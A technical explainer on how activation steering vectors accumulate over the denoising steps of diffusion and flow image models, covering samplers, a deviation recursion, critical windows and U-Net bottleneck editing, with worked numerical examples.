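# How activation steering accumulates over the denoising steps of diffusion and flow models

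## How diffusion and flow models generate, and what steering their hidden states means

Diffusion and flow models are neural networks that generate images, video, music or, in some designs, text by starting with random noise and removing it a little at a time. Activation steering changes such a network's output without retraining it, by adding a vector to its internal activations (its hidden states) while it runs. The vector might shift the output towards an older face or a different painting style, for example. Researchers developed the technique mainly on language models, which generate one token at a time, and have since applied it to image, video and sound generators. These generators run the same network many times on a single sample, so the effect of an edit in one run becomes part of the input to the next.

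### Noising and the sampling loop

Training begins with the easy direction, the destruction of data. Take a clean sample x_0 and draw Gaussian noise ε of the same size. A number t between 0 and 1, the noise level, sets how the two mix:

x_t = (1 − t)·x_0 + t·ε

At t = 0 the mixture x_t is the clean sample x_0, and at t = 1 it is pure noise ε. This straight-line method is called rectified flow. Esser, Kulal and colleagues (2024) adopted it for Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion 3 in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis*. As t rises, x_t moves from x_0 to ε at the constant velocity v = ε − x_0. During training the network receives x_t, t and usually a text prompt, and predicts that velocity.

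The model cannot predict the velocity exactly, because many different clean images could have produced the same noisy mixture. Under a squared-error loss, the best prediction is the average over all of them. Near t = 1, the mixture contains almost no information about the image, so the best guess at the clean sample is close to the mean of the training data for that prompt, which is a blur. Near t = 0, little is left to guess.

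Generation runs the other way. The sampler, the rule that turns predictions into a finished sample, starts from pure noise at t = 1. It evaluates the network, takes the predicted velocity and moves a small distance h against it:

x_next = x_t − h·v(x_t, t, prompt)

It then lowers t by h and repeats this until t reaches 0. This is Euler's method for solving a differential equation, and *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models* (Holderrieth and Erives, 2026) gives it as the basic sampling algorithm for flow models. Each pass through the loop is a denoising step, and the latent is the partly denoised sample passed from one step to the next.

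The number of steps varies widely between models. Holderrieth and Erives report 50 for Stable Diffusion 3. Meral, Oktay and colleagues (2026), in *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering*, use 40 with the related model SD3.5-M. Konovalova, Idrisov and Alanov (2026), in *SHIFT*, use 28 with the image model FLUX.1-dev and only 4 with FLUX.1-schnell, a version that its developers distilled, meaning they trained it further so that a few large steps are enough. Sampling takes more than one step because, although the path is straight for each single pair of image and noise, the network predicts an average over pairs, and that average changes as the latent moves. The sampler therefore follows a curve by taking short, straight steps.

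Older diffusion models often use DDIM instead of Euler's method. At each step, DDIM estimates the finished image from the current latent, then mixes a smaller amount of the predicted noise back in. In *General and Efficient Steering of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Belkin and Wang (2026) write DDIM with an adjustable amount of fresh random noise at each step. When that amount is zero, the starting noise, the prompt and the network fully determine the output.

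### Noise, clean sample and velocity

Many diffusion models predict the noise ε instead of the velocity, and a few predict the clean sample directly. For the purposes of sampling this is a difference of bookkeeping. Anyone who has x_t and t can compute all three quantities from any one of them, as long as t lies strictly between 0 and 1. Hats mark predictions:

| The network predicts | Velocity | Clean sample | Noise |
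|---|---|---|---|
| velocity v̂ | v̂ | x_t − t·v̂ | x_t + (1 − t)·v̂ |
| clean sample x̂_0 | (x_t − x̂_0) / t | x̂_0 | (x_t − (1 − t)·x̂_0) / t |
| noise ε̂ | (ε̂ − x_t) / (1 − t) | (x_t − t·ε̂) / (1 − t) | ε̂ |

We can check this with one pixel whose clean value is 2 and whose noise value is −1, so its velocity is −3. At t = 0.75 the mixture is 0.25·2 − 0.75 = −0.25. Subtracting t·v recovers the clean value, −0.25 + 2.25 = 2, and adding (1 − t)·v gives the noise, −0.25 − 0.75 = −1.

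*Score Distillation of Flow Matching Models* (Zhou, Gu and colleagues, 2025) derives these relations and extends them to older diffusion models, where the weights on data and noise do not add up to one. When two models have the same signal-to-noise ratio, their latents differ only by a scaling factor, and the ideal predictions of one can be converted into those of the other. The trained networks still differ because each training recipe puts more weight on some noise levels than on others. *Learning Anisotropic Prediction Targets for Flow Models* (2026) applies this by converting every kind of prediction to a velocity and then running the same sampler on all of them.

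The divisions in the table affect edits. At t = 0.9, changing the predicted noise by one unit changes the velocity by ten units. Equal changes in two models' raw outputs can therefore move the latent by quite different distances.

### Inside the network

Most current image and video generators run the whole loop on a compressed version of the image, called a latent, rather than on pixels. A separate network, an autoencoder, compresses the image, and a decoder turns the last latent back into pixels. According to Lu's (2026) textbook on generative models, the latent in the first generation of Stable Diffusion has four channels and an eighth of the image's height and width. A 512 × 512 colour image therefore shrinks from 786,432 numbers to 16,384.

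The network inside the loop usually has one of two designs. The older is the U-Net, the backbone of the first Stable Diffusion models, DALL-E 2 and Imagen. Its encoder passes the input through layers of falling resolution and rising channel count, a middle block called the bottleneck processes the smallest version, and a decoder brings it back to full size. In Lu's example, an input of 3 channels at 256 × 256 reaches the bottleneck as 128 channels at 16 × 16. Skip connections link each encoder layer to the decoder layer of the same resolution and carry the fine detail that the bottleneck has lost. The prompt enters through cross-attention, which passes information only from text to image, with each position in the image drawing on the prompt tokens relevant to it.

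The newer design, the diffusion transformer, cuts the latent into small patches (2 × 2 in Stable Diffusion 3), turns each into a token and passes the tokens through a stack of identical blocks that keep the same resolution. Each block receives the noise level as a set of scaling and shifting factors. In the version that Esser and colleagues introduced, the prompt's tokens pass through the blocks too. Text and image form two streams with separate weights, connected by a joint attention operation in which every token can draw on every other. The image can therefore change the text tokens, which it cannot do in a U-Net. *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* (2026) infers from this that the text tokens come to hold information about the current state of the image, which later blocks can use, and treats these tokens as cues for refining the image. FLUX.1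 has both two-stream blocks like these and blocks that merge text and image into one sequence with shared weights.

### What survives from one step to the next

The latent carries over from one denoising step to the next. So do the network's weights, the encoded prompt (which a frozen text encoder supplies) and the steering vector, if there is one, all of which stay fixed throughout a generation. At each step the network computes its hidden states afresh from the latent, the noise level and the prompt, and discards them once it has made its prediction.

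This also holds for the text stream. Suppose an edit changes the text tokens halfway through the network at step 10. At step 11 the text stream starts again from the same encoded prompt, and the edit affects it only through joint attention to image tokens computed from the altered latent. An edit to the hidden states can therefore affect later steps only by changing the prediction, which in turn changes the latent.

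Some faster samplers are an exception. Multistep methods such as DPM-Solver++(2M), which Lu describes, store the previous prediction and combine it with the current one, so an edit at one step affects the latent twice, once directly and once through the stored prediction. The model still computes its hidden states from scratch at each step.

### Steering vectors

Let h be a hidden state at some chosen place in the network. Steering replaces it with

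h + α·v

where v is the steering vector and α, the steering strength, is a number that sets how hard to push. (The letter v does double duty in this literature; a steering vector lives among the hidden states and has nothing to do with the velocity of the latent.) A negative α pushes away from whatever v stands for. The place where the addition happens is the intervention site: the output of a block, say, or the text stream at a given depth.

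The usual way to find v is to run the model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect and to average the difference in the hidden states:

v = average over pairs of (h with the concept − h without it)

Konovalova and colleagues pair prompts such as "an elephant" and "an elephant in cyberpunk style". A single pair also captures details specific to its prompts, but these tend to cancel over many pairs, leaving what the concept adds each time. They use 20 pairs for concrete objects and 135 for nudity, which they want the model to stop producing, and they keep a separate direction for each token position in the text stream. *TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (2026) applies the same method to an audio model, but averages the activations over the length of the clip and computes a new vector for every denoising step. Konovalova and colleagues compute their directions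 only at the first step and reuse them at all the others.

Steering only the update that a transformer block computes leaves out part of the concept. The block takes in a state X and adds an update R to it, so its output is X + R. X⁻ and R⁻ are the values for the prompt without the concept, and X⁺ and R⁺ are the values for the prompt with it. Adding the difference R⁺ − R⁻ to the update gives an output of X⁻ + R⁺. The target is X⁺ + R⁺, so the output lacks the part of the concept already present in the incoming state. Konovalova and colleagues therefore steer the block's whole output, adding the difference between the two whole outputs. This reproduces the target exactly for a single pair of prompts, but only approximately when the difference is averaged over many pairs.

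Steering vectors can also come from methods other than averaging. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (2026) trains a linear classifier to tell, for example, old faces from the rest by their hidden states, and uses the direction that best separates the two groups as the steering vector. Meral and colleagues use optimisation, starting from image models that other groups had improved with reinforcement learning. They fit a set of constant vectors that, when added to the original model, make its velocity match that of the improved one. On a model tuned to render written text correctly, the fitted vectors recover 94.4% of the improvement, while mean differences recover only 21.5%. Constant vectors can therefore have a large effect in a diffusion transformer, but the mean difference is not always the best one to use.

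Steering vectors can also come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few features from a large set. People can interpret many of these features. Each feature has a direction in the space of hidden states, and *TADA!* builds a steering vector by adding the directions of the features that score highest for a concept.

Values of α from different papers are not directly comparable. Some groups scale v to length one, so α alone sets the size of the steering. Meral and colleagues set α to 1 and let the length of v determine the size.

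### Guidance, and which steps are early

Nearly every text-to-image model also uses classifier-free guidance, which exaggerates the effect of the prompt. At each denoising step the network runs twice on the same latent, once with the prompt (the conditional pass) and once with an empty one (the unconditional pass). The sampler then uses

v_uncond + w·(v_cond − v_uncond)

in place of a single prediction, where both v's are velocities and w is the guidance scale. At w = 1 this is just the conditional prediction. Holderrieth and Erives give a range of 2.0 to 5.0 for Stable Diffusion 3. FLUX.1-dev is an exception, since its developers trained the effect of guidance into the network and it needs only one pass per step. Where there are two passes, a steering vector can go into either or both, and the choice changes how strongly it acts.

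Early steps are the high-noise steps at the start of generation, where t is near 1, and late steps are the low-noise steps near the end. "Early" and "late" are less ambiguous than values of t because papers count t in opposite directions. In the notes by Holderrieth and Erives and in *Equivalent Flows, Unequal Learning* (2026), t = 1 is the clean sample. The middle step also doesn't have to fall at t = 0.5. Meral and colleagues split the 40 steps of SD3.5-M into two equal halves at t = 0.75, because half the steps in that model's schedule fall in the noisiest quarter of the range. According to them, early steps set the layout of an image and late steps refine its detail.

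At the first denoising step, the steered and unsteered runs share the same starting noise and differ only in the added vector. From the second step on, the network computes the steered run's hidden states from a latent that earlier edits have already changed, and steering adds the same vector to them again. Language models also have feedback, through the tokens they have already written, but a diffusion model revises its entire sample at every step and can in principle undo at one step what it did at the last. The question is how the effects of one edit accumulate when it is repeated 4, 28 or 50 times.

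## How a change at one step reaches the finished sample

Suppose a steered run and an unsteered run share the same starting noise and prompt, and d_t is the difference between their latents at noise level t. This difference is zero when denoising starts, and d_0 is the total effect of steering on the finished latent. To predict d_0, we need to know how a single denoising step changes the difference.

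### A recursion for the deviation

Within a step, the velocities of the two runs differ because of d_t and because of the new edit. If both are small, then to a good approximation

change in velocity = V_t·d_t + J_t·e_t

Here e_t is the edit to the hidden states, which is the steering strength times the steering vector. The matrix J_t holds the network's sensitivity to the edit, meaning how much each component of the velocity moves when a hidden state at the intervention site moves. V_t holds the velocity's sensitivity to the latent. For Euler's method with step size h, this gives

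d_next = A_t·d_t + B_t·J_t·e_t, with A_t = I − h·V_t and B_t = −h

where I is the identity matrix. DDIM has a different A_t and B_t, but the form is the same. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Path Cost, Unequal Output Effects*, derive the recursion for samplers that add fresh noise as well, and carry it through the decoder to the finished image. *Sensitivity Analysis for Diffusion Models* (2025) uses the continuous version, a differential equation that runs alongside the sampler.

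With three steps, numbered in the order they happen, applying the recursion repeatedly gives

d_final = A_3·A_2·B_1·J_1·e_1 + A_3·B_2·J_2·e_2 + B_3·J_3·e_3

So the final deviation is the sum of the edits, each multiplied by the matrix A of every later step. In a 50-step run, the first edit passes through 49 of these matrices and the last through none. The matrices can shrink a change in one direction, stretch it in another, and rotate it.

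We can say more about A_t by using the relation between velocity and clean sample, v = (x_t − x̂_0)/t. Write G_t for the sensitivity of the network's clean-sample prediction x̂_0 to the latent. Then

A_t = (1 − h/t)·I + (h/t)·G_t

Each step shrinks every deviation by the same proportion, then adds back whatever part of it appears in the predicted clean sample. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) splits the velocity's sensitivity the same way, into uniform contraction of noise and amplification of signal. A deviation grows in directions where G_t is larger than 1, meaning the predicted image moves further than the latent did, and shrinks where G_t is smaller than 1. In the last step h equals t, so the output is the predicted clean sample.

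### Why adding up the edits is not enough

*When Geometry Aligns* (Faramarzi, Lamb and Rish, 2026) uses a simpler formula to argue that the damage from mirroring the output of a single attention head, while leaving the other heads alone, builds up over denoising steps. It estimates the total deviation as the sum of D_t·J_t·E_t over the steps, where E_t is the change to the attention output and D_t is the sampler's weight, called B_t above. The paper labels the formula a heuristic. The formula leaves out every A, which amounts to assuming that each later step passes earlier deviations along unchanged.

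They also suggest that a diffusion transformer may become more sensitive, relative to a transformer that runs once, as the number of steps grows. This doesn't follow from the sum for a flow model, where B_t is the step size. Doubling the number of steps doubles the number of terms but halves the size of each, so the total stays roughly the same.

Lee and Lee (2026) derive a related bound in *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold*, for a different technique that nudges the latent at each step along the gradient of a classifier or other scoring function. They note that an error at one step corrupts the input to the next, but their bound adds up the per-step errors without multiplying each by a factor for the later steps. For networks that predict noise, the bound grows without limit as the starting point approaches pure noise, because recovering the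 clean sample requires dividing by 1 − t. The bound helps locate where errors enter, but it doesn't measure how much of each error survives.

Guo and colleagues tested whether the missing factors make a practical difference. They used caching, which reuses an old prediction instead of running the network again and introduces an error of known size. They divided 64 steps into eight windows, cached within one window at a time, and compared the resulting image error with two predictions. The first multiplied the local errors by the later factors, and it ranked the windows almost perfectly in four image models, with rank correlations of 0.95 to 0.98. The second summed the squares of the local errors without the later factors, and its correlations ranged from −0.90 to 0.50, which means that in one model the windows with the largest local errors tended to do the least harm. *EpaCache* (2026) also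 relies on errors at some steps affecting the result more than others. It measures how the error from an isolated reuse at each step propagates, and refreshes the prediction more often at the sensitive steps.

Edits at different steps can also cancel each other. Guo and colleagues constructed a small Gaussian example with 24 steps and two sequences of pushes that have equal path cost, a measure of how easily one could tell the pushed trajectories from the originals. The pushes in one sequence reinforce each other and shift the output distribution almost as much as the path cost allows, while those in the other leave it unchanged. The contributions of a fixed steering vector can also point in different directions, because J_t and the later factors change from step to step.

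### One mode: the sampler undoes most early pushes

Take a single pixel whose clean value follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and width (standard deviation) s. At noise level t the latent is Gaussian too, with variance t² + (1 − t)²s². The exact velocity is proportional to the latent, and the flow simply rescales each latent in step with the width of the distribution. A push that displaces the latent at time t therefore reaches the end multiplied by

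s / √(t² + (1 − t)²·s²)

| Width s | Push at t = 1 | t = 0.5 | t = 0.1 | t = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 1.90 | 1.11 | 1 |

When s = 0.1, the data vary little, and the sampler removes nine tenths of a push made at the start. If we push equally hard throughout sampling, integrating the multiplier over t gives a final displacement of 0.31 of the total push, whereas simply adding the pushes would give all of it. Pushes in the noisier half of the range contribute less than a quarter of the final displacement.

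The same thing happens with only four Euler steps of size 0.25, at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The factors A for the last three steps are 0.67, 0.51 and 0.11. A displacement of 1 from the first step ends up as 0.67·0.51·0.11 = 0.04, one from the second as 0.06, and one from the third as 0.11. One from the fourth step is unchanged, so it makes up about 83% of the total displacement in the finished sample.

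It would be wrong to conclude that early pushes are always weak, as the lower rows show. When the data vary three times as much as the noise, a push at the start arrives three times as large. Real images have both kinds of direction. In the unedited images that Guo and colleagues generated with ADM, a U-Net model, overall brightness varied about 25 times as much as a fine striped pattern. Brightness responded most to pushes in the first of eight windows, and the stripes to pushes in the fourth. One transformer model, JiT-B, responded most to the first window for every pattern they show. (They gave the pushes equal path cost, which allows smaller displacements at steps where the sampler adds less noise, so these are not equal pushes in the sense of the table.)

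Lee and Lee describe the pull towards realistic images as weak at high noise and very strong as the noise nears zero. This is still consistent with the first row of the table, because an early push passes through all the later steps, including those where the pull is strongest, while a late push meets a strong pull for only a short time.

These results assume an exact velocity. A trained network may not make the same correction once the latent is unlike anything in its training data. This drift can spoil an image, as later evidence on quality will show.

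### Two modes: the same push can vanish or decide the outcome

Now let the clean value be either +1 or −1, with equal probability. We might think of two classes of image, with everything else stripped away. The best prediction of the clean value is a weighted average of the two, tanh((1 − t)x/t²), so the velocity is

v = (x − tanh((1 − t)x/t²)) / t

The velocity is zero at the midpoint, x = 0. Near it, a small displacement x moves the prediction by (1 − t)x/t². This is smaller than the displacement itself while 1 − t is less than t², which holds until t falls to (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. Deviations from the midpoint shrink to 75% of their initial size by then, and grow afterwards. They return to their initial size at about t = 0.44. Near the midpoint, they reach 4.6 times that size at t = 0.3 and almost 600 times at t = 0.2.

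Trajectories of a deterministic sampler can't cross in one dimension, so a latent below zero ends at −1 and one above zero ends at +1. This lets us follow one sample exactly, from its start at −0.22 to its end at −1 if we don't push it. The table gives its position at several noise levels and what happens if we push it up by 0.2 there. The last column gives the share of all samples on their way to −1 that end at +1 instead after the same push.

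| Time of the push, t | Position before the push | Where the sample ends | Share of all such samples that switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.22 | −1 | 16% |
| 0.8 | −0.18 | +1 | 19% |
| 0.6 | −0.16 | +1 | 21% |
| 0.5 | −0.18 | +1 | 19% |
| 0.4 | −0.25 | −1 | 14% |
| 0.3 | −0.42 | −1 | 5% |
| 0.2 | −0.61 | −1 | 0.1% |

The push works in the middle of the run but fails at the start and again later. When it works, a displacement of 0.2 grows to a difference of 2 in the finished sample, and when it fails, the displacement disappears. Adding up the pushes would predict neither result, because it would give a final displacement of 0.2 in every row. Spreading the same total push evenly over the run switches about 12% of samples, fewer than a single push at any of the first five times in the table, because part of the total arrives too late to switch most samples.

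If enough steps remain, the examples show that the loop corrects a change that does not alter the latent's most likely explanation, such as a deviation in a direction where the data hardly vary. It amplifies a change that favors one explanation over others that are still almost as likely. It also amplifies an early change along a direction in which the data vary a lot.

*A Quantitative Approximation Framework for Flow Distillation in Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a worst-case bound on how far two nearby trajectories can separate. The bound can become very large at low noise when the data has sharply separated modes. This is compatible with the bottom row of the table because, at low noise, the midpoint is extremely unstable but hardly any samples are still near it.

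### Critical windows

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023) analyse the two-point example in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, using a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. They compare generation with a physical system that is symmetric until it falls to one side. At first, the midpoint between the data points is a stable resting point, and the sampler pulls random fluctuations back towards it. After a critical time, the midpoint becomes unstable and two new resting points separate from it, one leading to each data point. In their account, fluctuations close to the critical time determine which data point the sample reaches. Fluctuations well before that time are irrelevant, and those well after it die out around the nearer resting point.

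Their critical value, 0.6436, is the weight on the data in a latent whose total variance stays constant, not a value of t. The corresponding signal-to-noise ratio occurs at t = 0.54 on the straight-line scale. This differs from 0.618 because the sampler and the scaling differ. In their scaling, a deterministic sampler has no shrinking phase in this example, and deviations from the midpoint grow from the start, though very slowly. *Steering Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models by Breaking Detailed Balance* (2026) points out that researchers also define the critical point differently. Some use the moment when a resting point of the dynamics splits, and others use the moment when the probability density at the midpoint changes from a peak to a valley. By the density definition, the critical point of the two-point example is t = 0.5. An exact "moment of decision" is therefore partly a convention,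 although all three values of t fall in the same part of the run.

For images, which have thousands of dimensions and many classes, a useful guide is *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models* (Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues, 2024), which analyzes the limit of many dimensions and large datasets. At first the latent is close to random noise and belongs to no class. At a "speciation" time its class becomes fixed, and from then on the sampler fills in features of that class. (If the network has learned the training set exactly, there is a further regime in which the sample collapses onto a training image.) The speciation time depends on Λ, the variance of the data along the direction of greatest variation. Speciation happens at the noise level where noising has reduced that variance to about 1, the variance of the noise. If Λ is 100, this is at about t = 0.91 on the straight-line scale, so large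 differences between classes are settled very early in generation.

They also measure how committed a run is to a class at time t. They stop the run, make two copies of the latent, continue each with its own fresh noise, and record how often both end in the same class. With two equally likely classes, this fraction rises from one half when the copies are made early to 1 when they are made late. In their theory, as the number of dimensions grows, the barrier between the classes grows and the rise becomes a sharp threshold. Experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and LSUN images support the predicted times.

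The copying test needs a sampler with fresh noise, since two copies in a deterministic run would stay identical. Li and Chen (2024), in *Critical windows*, avoid this requirement by adding noise to a finished sample up to some level and then denoising it again. With a picture of a brown cat, a little noise gives back a brown cat, more noise gives a cat of any colour, and a great deal gives any image. They prove bounds on the noise levels at which these changes happen, assuming the data form separate clusters and the network is perfect. The bounds depend on the logarithm of the distances between clusters. When clusters are nested inside larger clusters, the sampler selects between the most distant groups first and between closer ones later. An edit can therefore come too late to change the animal but early enough to change its colour.

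*Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same three regimes, with the same criteria for their boundaries, in models that generate discrete symbols instead of continuous values. *Dynamical Regimes of Multimodal Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that in models that generate two coupled kinds of data, the coupling makes speciation happen at separate times. If this holds for large trained models, a single steering schedule might work for one kind of data but act at the wrong steps for the other.

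Sakamoto and Sakamoto (2026), in *The Geometry of Phase Transitions in Generative Dynamics via Projection Caustics*, look for critical windows in individual runs. In their theory, these windows occur near latents that are equally close to two or more parts of the data, like the midpoint in the example above. The direction of denoising turns abruptly there, so they perturb the latent slightly and measure how much the direction changes. On a small CIFAR-10 model, they applied classifier guidance, which pushes the latent towards a chosen class, in about 10 of 250 steps. When they applied it inside the unstable band, 96% of images reached the target class, compared with 4% when they applied it in a band of similar length elsewhere or used no guidance.

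This striking contrast shows that timing matters a great deal, but it is weaker evidence that the object in the image changed. The experiment used 25 images per condition, and the effective band lies at low noise, where the class should already be settled according to the theory of speciation. Accuracy was also measured by a classifier, and Lee and Lee warn that strong guidance can produce patterns that a classifier assigns to a class even though they don't resemble it.

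In these theories, random fluctuations before the critical time average out, but a steering vector can push the same way at every step. While the midpoint is stable, a steady push keeps the latent slightly to one side of it. When the midpoint becomes unstable, that offset can determine which side the sample ends up on. So early steering may matter even while the sampler is correcting each individual push.

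### Saturation

Once a sample has moved into the target mode, further pushes in the same direction have little effect. In the two-point example at t = 0.4, the prediction at the midpoint moves 3.75 times as far as the latent. At x = 0.5, it moves only 0.34 times as far, because the network already predicts a value close to +1. The next steps therefore shrink any additional displacement, and the final value cannot exceed +1 however many pushes we add.

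The linear recursion is limited because it assumes that doubling an edit doubles its effect. Guo and colleagues compared linear predictions with the effects of ordinary-sized edits in DiT, a diffusion transformer. The predictions identified the most sensitive window for each of three patterns, but the actual peaks were 37%, 48% and 88% as high as predicted. Saturation could explain this shortfall, but so could other nonlinear effects.

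In a real image, late edits can still change features that are not yet settled. Using Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, Sakamoto and Sakamoto switched the prompt from a golden retriever in a meadow to a volcanic eruption after the model had, by their measure, committed. The result was still a golden retriever, but with lava-like elements. Reversing the prompts produced a volcano with features of a dog. In a separate test, noise injected in the late windows had little effect on the image.

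A steering vector has no such built-in limit. Its size doesn't depend on whether the latent already shows the target attribute, so it keeps pushing after the attribute is in place. Earlier in the run, the remaining steps can remove the excess, but near t = 0 the multiplier in the one-mode example is close to 1, so whatever the last edits add stays in the sample.

### Deterministic and stochastic samplers

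So far the tables have assumed a deterministic sampler. A stochastic sampler such as DDPM adds fresh noise at each step and compensates with a stronger pull towards likely latents. We can compare the two in the one-mode example by giving the pushed and unpushed runs identical fresh noise. For an ideal DDPM sampler with many small steps, the multiplier becomes

(1 − t)·s² / (t² + (1 − t)²·s²)

With s = 0.1, a push at t = 0.1 reaches the finished sample at 0.50 of its original size instead of 0.74, and a push at t = 0.5 reaches it at 0.02 instead of 0.20. A push at t = 1 disappears for any value of s.

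When the data has two modes, fresh noise during sampling makes the outcome of a push random. If a latent sits at the midpoint between the modes and we push it by 0.2 towards +1, a deterministic sampler takes it to +1 every time. The ideal stochastic sampler does so in 50% of runs if the push comes at t = 1, 61% at t = 0.6 and 96% at t = 0.3. Raya and Ambrogioni's statement that early fluctuations are irrelevant fits the stochastic sampler, but with the deterministic sampler, a push at the very start still switched 16% of samples.

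They found that even deterministic samplers can start late. Image quality stayed roughly constant as they moved the starting point closer to the critical time, then fell sharply. With five DDIM steps on CIFAR-10, a suitable late start improved FID, a standard measure of distance from real images, from 44.6 to 26.4 (lower is better). These results concern the quality of a whole collection of images, so they don't mean that changing the early part of one run leaves that image unchanged.

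Fresh noise also helps when a sample lands between two modes. *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM* (2026) analyses the line joining two modes, which has a point where their pulls balance. Errors in the network's predictions shift that point. A deterministic sampler can move a latent away from it only through the velocity, which is close to zero there, whereas fresh noise can move the latent to one side. A steering push that carries a sample only to the middle could therefore leave it as a mixture of the two classes, especially when few steps remain.

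## Editing the U-Net bottleneck and the part of the update that receives the edit

Kwon, Jeong and Uh (2022) began the systematic steering of diffusion activations with *Diffusion Models Already Have a Semantic Latent Space*. They used image generators that other groups had trained and that took no text prompt. Without changing the weights, they added vectors to the activations at the U-Net's bottleneck, which they named h-space. To edit a photograph, they ran the deterministic sampler backwards to find the starting noise that reproduces it, then generated the picture again with the added vectors. The edits made faces smile or look younger, and they also worked on dogs of breeds that rarely smile in the training data.

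They chose the bottleneck partly because no skip connection feeds into it and partly after testing edits at other layers. In their U-Net for 256 × 256 images, the bottleneck has 512 channels at 8 × 8 resolution. Edits to the two adjacent layers worked but were hard to tune. Edits to the six earlier layers changed almost nothing, and edits to later layers left severe artifacts. Later groups mostly kept using the bottleneck. *CASL* (2026), for example, trains sparse autoencoders on it.

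### The two terms of a DDIM step

These models mix data and noise as x_t = √a·x_0 + √(1 − a)·ε, where a, the cumulative signal level, rises from nearly 0 to 1 during generation. A deterministic DDIM step is a sum of two terms:

x_next = √a_next·x̂_0 + √(1 − a_next)·ε̂, with x̂_0 = (x_t − √(1 − a)·ε̂)/√a

The first term of the update is the predicted clean image, and the second points back towards the noisy latent. Both depend on the predicted noise ε̂ but with opposite signs, so changing ε̂ pushes them in opposite directions. Kwon and colleagues argue that these changes cancel, so editing both terms has no effect. Their asymmetric reverse process (Asyrp) instead uses the edited prediction only in the first term and an unedited prediction from the same latent in the second. This requires the network to make two predictions at every edited step.

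Suppose the edit changes the predicted noise by Δ in a step that takes a from 0.50 to 0.52. Δ enters the next latent with weight −√0.52 = −0.721 through the first term and √0.48 = +0.693 through the second. If both terms receive the edit, these weights nearly cancel, leaving −0.028. If only the first term receives it, the weight is −0.721, about 25 times as large in magnitude.

So the cancellation within a step does occur. Their proof then treats the remainder as negligible because each step changes the noise level so little. With a per-step noise variance of 0.001, the largest in their example, the weight at a = 0.50 is only −0.0007.

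### Small weights over many steps

Smaller steps also mean more steps, however, and the proof covers only one. To add up a whole run, divide the latent by √a and write r = √((1 − a)/a) for the ratio of noise to signal. With y = x_t/√a, the DDIM step becomes

y_next = y + (r_next − r)·ε̂

If the edit changes ε̂ by the same Δ at every step, it contributes (r_2 − r_1)·Δ, then (r_3 − r_2)·Δ, and so on. The sum telescopes: every intermediate r appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and only the ends remain. Between a = 0.50, where r = 1, and the finished image, where r = 0, the total is −Δ, however many steps there are. Starting at a = 0.01 makes it −9.95·Δ. (These are the direct contributions alone. The network's response to the altered latent multiplies them by the later factors of the deviation recursion.)

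If only the first term receives the edit, each step contributes −r·Δ, and the sum over steps does not telescope. The table compares the totals from r = 1 to r = 0, with equal steps in r.

| Number of steps | Edit in both terms | Edit in the first term only |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1·Δ | −2.5·Δ |
| 40 | −1·Δ | −20.5·Δ |
| 1,000 | −1·Δ | −500.5·Δ |

The asymmetric edit's total grows almost in proportion to the number of steps. Kwon and colleagues account for this when they train edits with 40 steps and generate with 1,000, multiplying each edit by 40/1,000 to keep the sum over the run constant. This scaling would change the 1,000-step total in the table from −500.5 to −20.0, close to the 40-step total. Their images showed about the same amount of change at both step counts, with better quality at 1,000.

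They also tested the cancellation. Adding random noise to the prediction in both terms left the finished picture almost identical to the original, while adding a small amount in the first term alone spoiled it. This is weak evidence about steering, because independent random draws largely average out over the run, unlike a steady push, and because a denoiser removes pixel noise anyway.

*Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (Haas et al., 2023) reports that bottleneck edits do work when applied to both terms. The asymmetric process only amplifies them, and the two kinds of edit look very similar once the strength is rescaled. This follows from the formulas above, since multiplying Δ by r/(r − r_next) in a symmetric step gives exactly the asymmetric step. This factor is 25.5 for the step from 0.50 to 0.52, and 1 for a last step that ends at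 r = 0. The match is exact for a change in the predicted noise but only approximate for a change in the bottleneck, because the layers in between are not linear. A single overall rescaling is also approximate, because the factor varies from step to step.

The asymmetric process therefore strengthens the edit, most of all when steps are small, but steering doesn't depend on it. Kouzelis, Plitsis and colleagues (2024) later applied the edit to both terms of the update in *Enabling Local Editing in Diffusion Models by Joint and Individual Component Analysis* and could still open and close the eyes in a portrait.

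### Three intervals

Kwon and colleagues edit only during the early steps, then continue with plain DDIM, and finish with a stretch in which the sampler adds fresh noise at each step to improve fine detail. They set the boundaries with LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. They stop editing once the clean image predicted in the unedited run comes within an LPIPS distance of about 0.33 of the original photograph. If the target is far from the source, as measured by the text encoder of CLIP (a model that matches images with captions), they lower this threshold to edit for longer.

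The timesteps count down from 1,000 to 0. The edit that adds a smile stops at 513, the Pixar style at 446 and the style of a Frida Kahlo self-portrait at 321, so the smile edit lasts a little under half of the run and the Kahlo edit about two thirds. For all the edits to photographs of faces, the added noise begins at 167. The attribute hardly appeared when editing stopped too early, and the image deteriorated when it stopped too late.

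The boundary is a reasonable but indirect guess at when editing should stop. It marks when the unedited image has nearly settled, and a steered image may settle at a different time. The researchers chose the value 0.33 by eye and used it on all five datasets. For the last interval, they attribute most of the lost quality to DDIM itself, since unedited reconstructions show the same graininess.

### Finding directions and adding them up

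For each attribute, Kwon and colleagues trained a small network that takes in the bottleneck state and the noise level and returns the vector to add. They trained it to make the difference between the edited and unedited predictions of the clean image match, as measured by CLIP, the difference between two captions such as "face" and "smiling face". They also penalized other changes. Training took about 20 minutes on three graphics cards.

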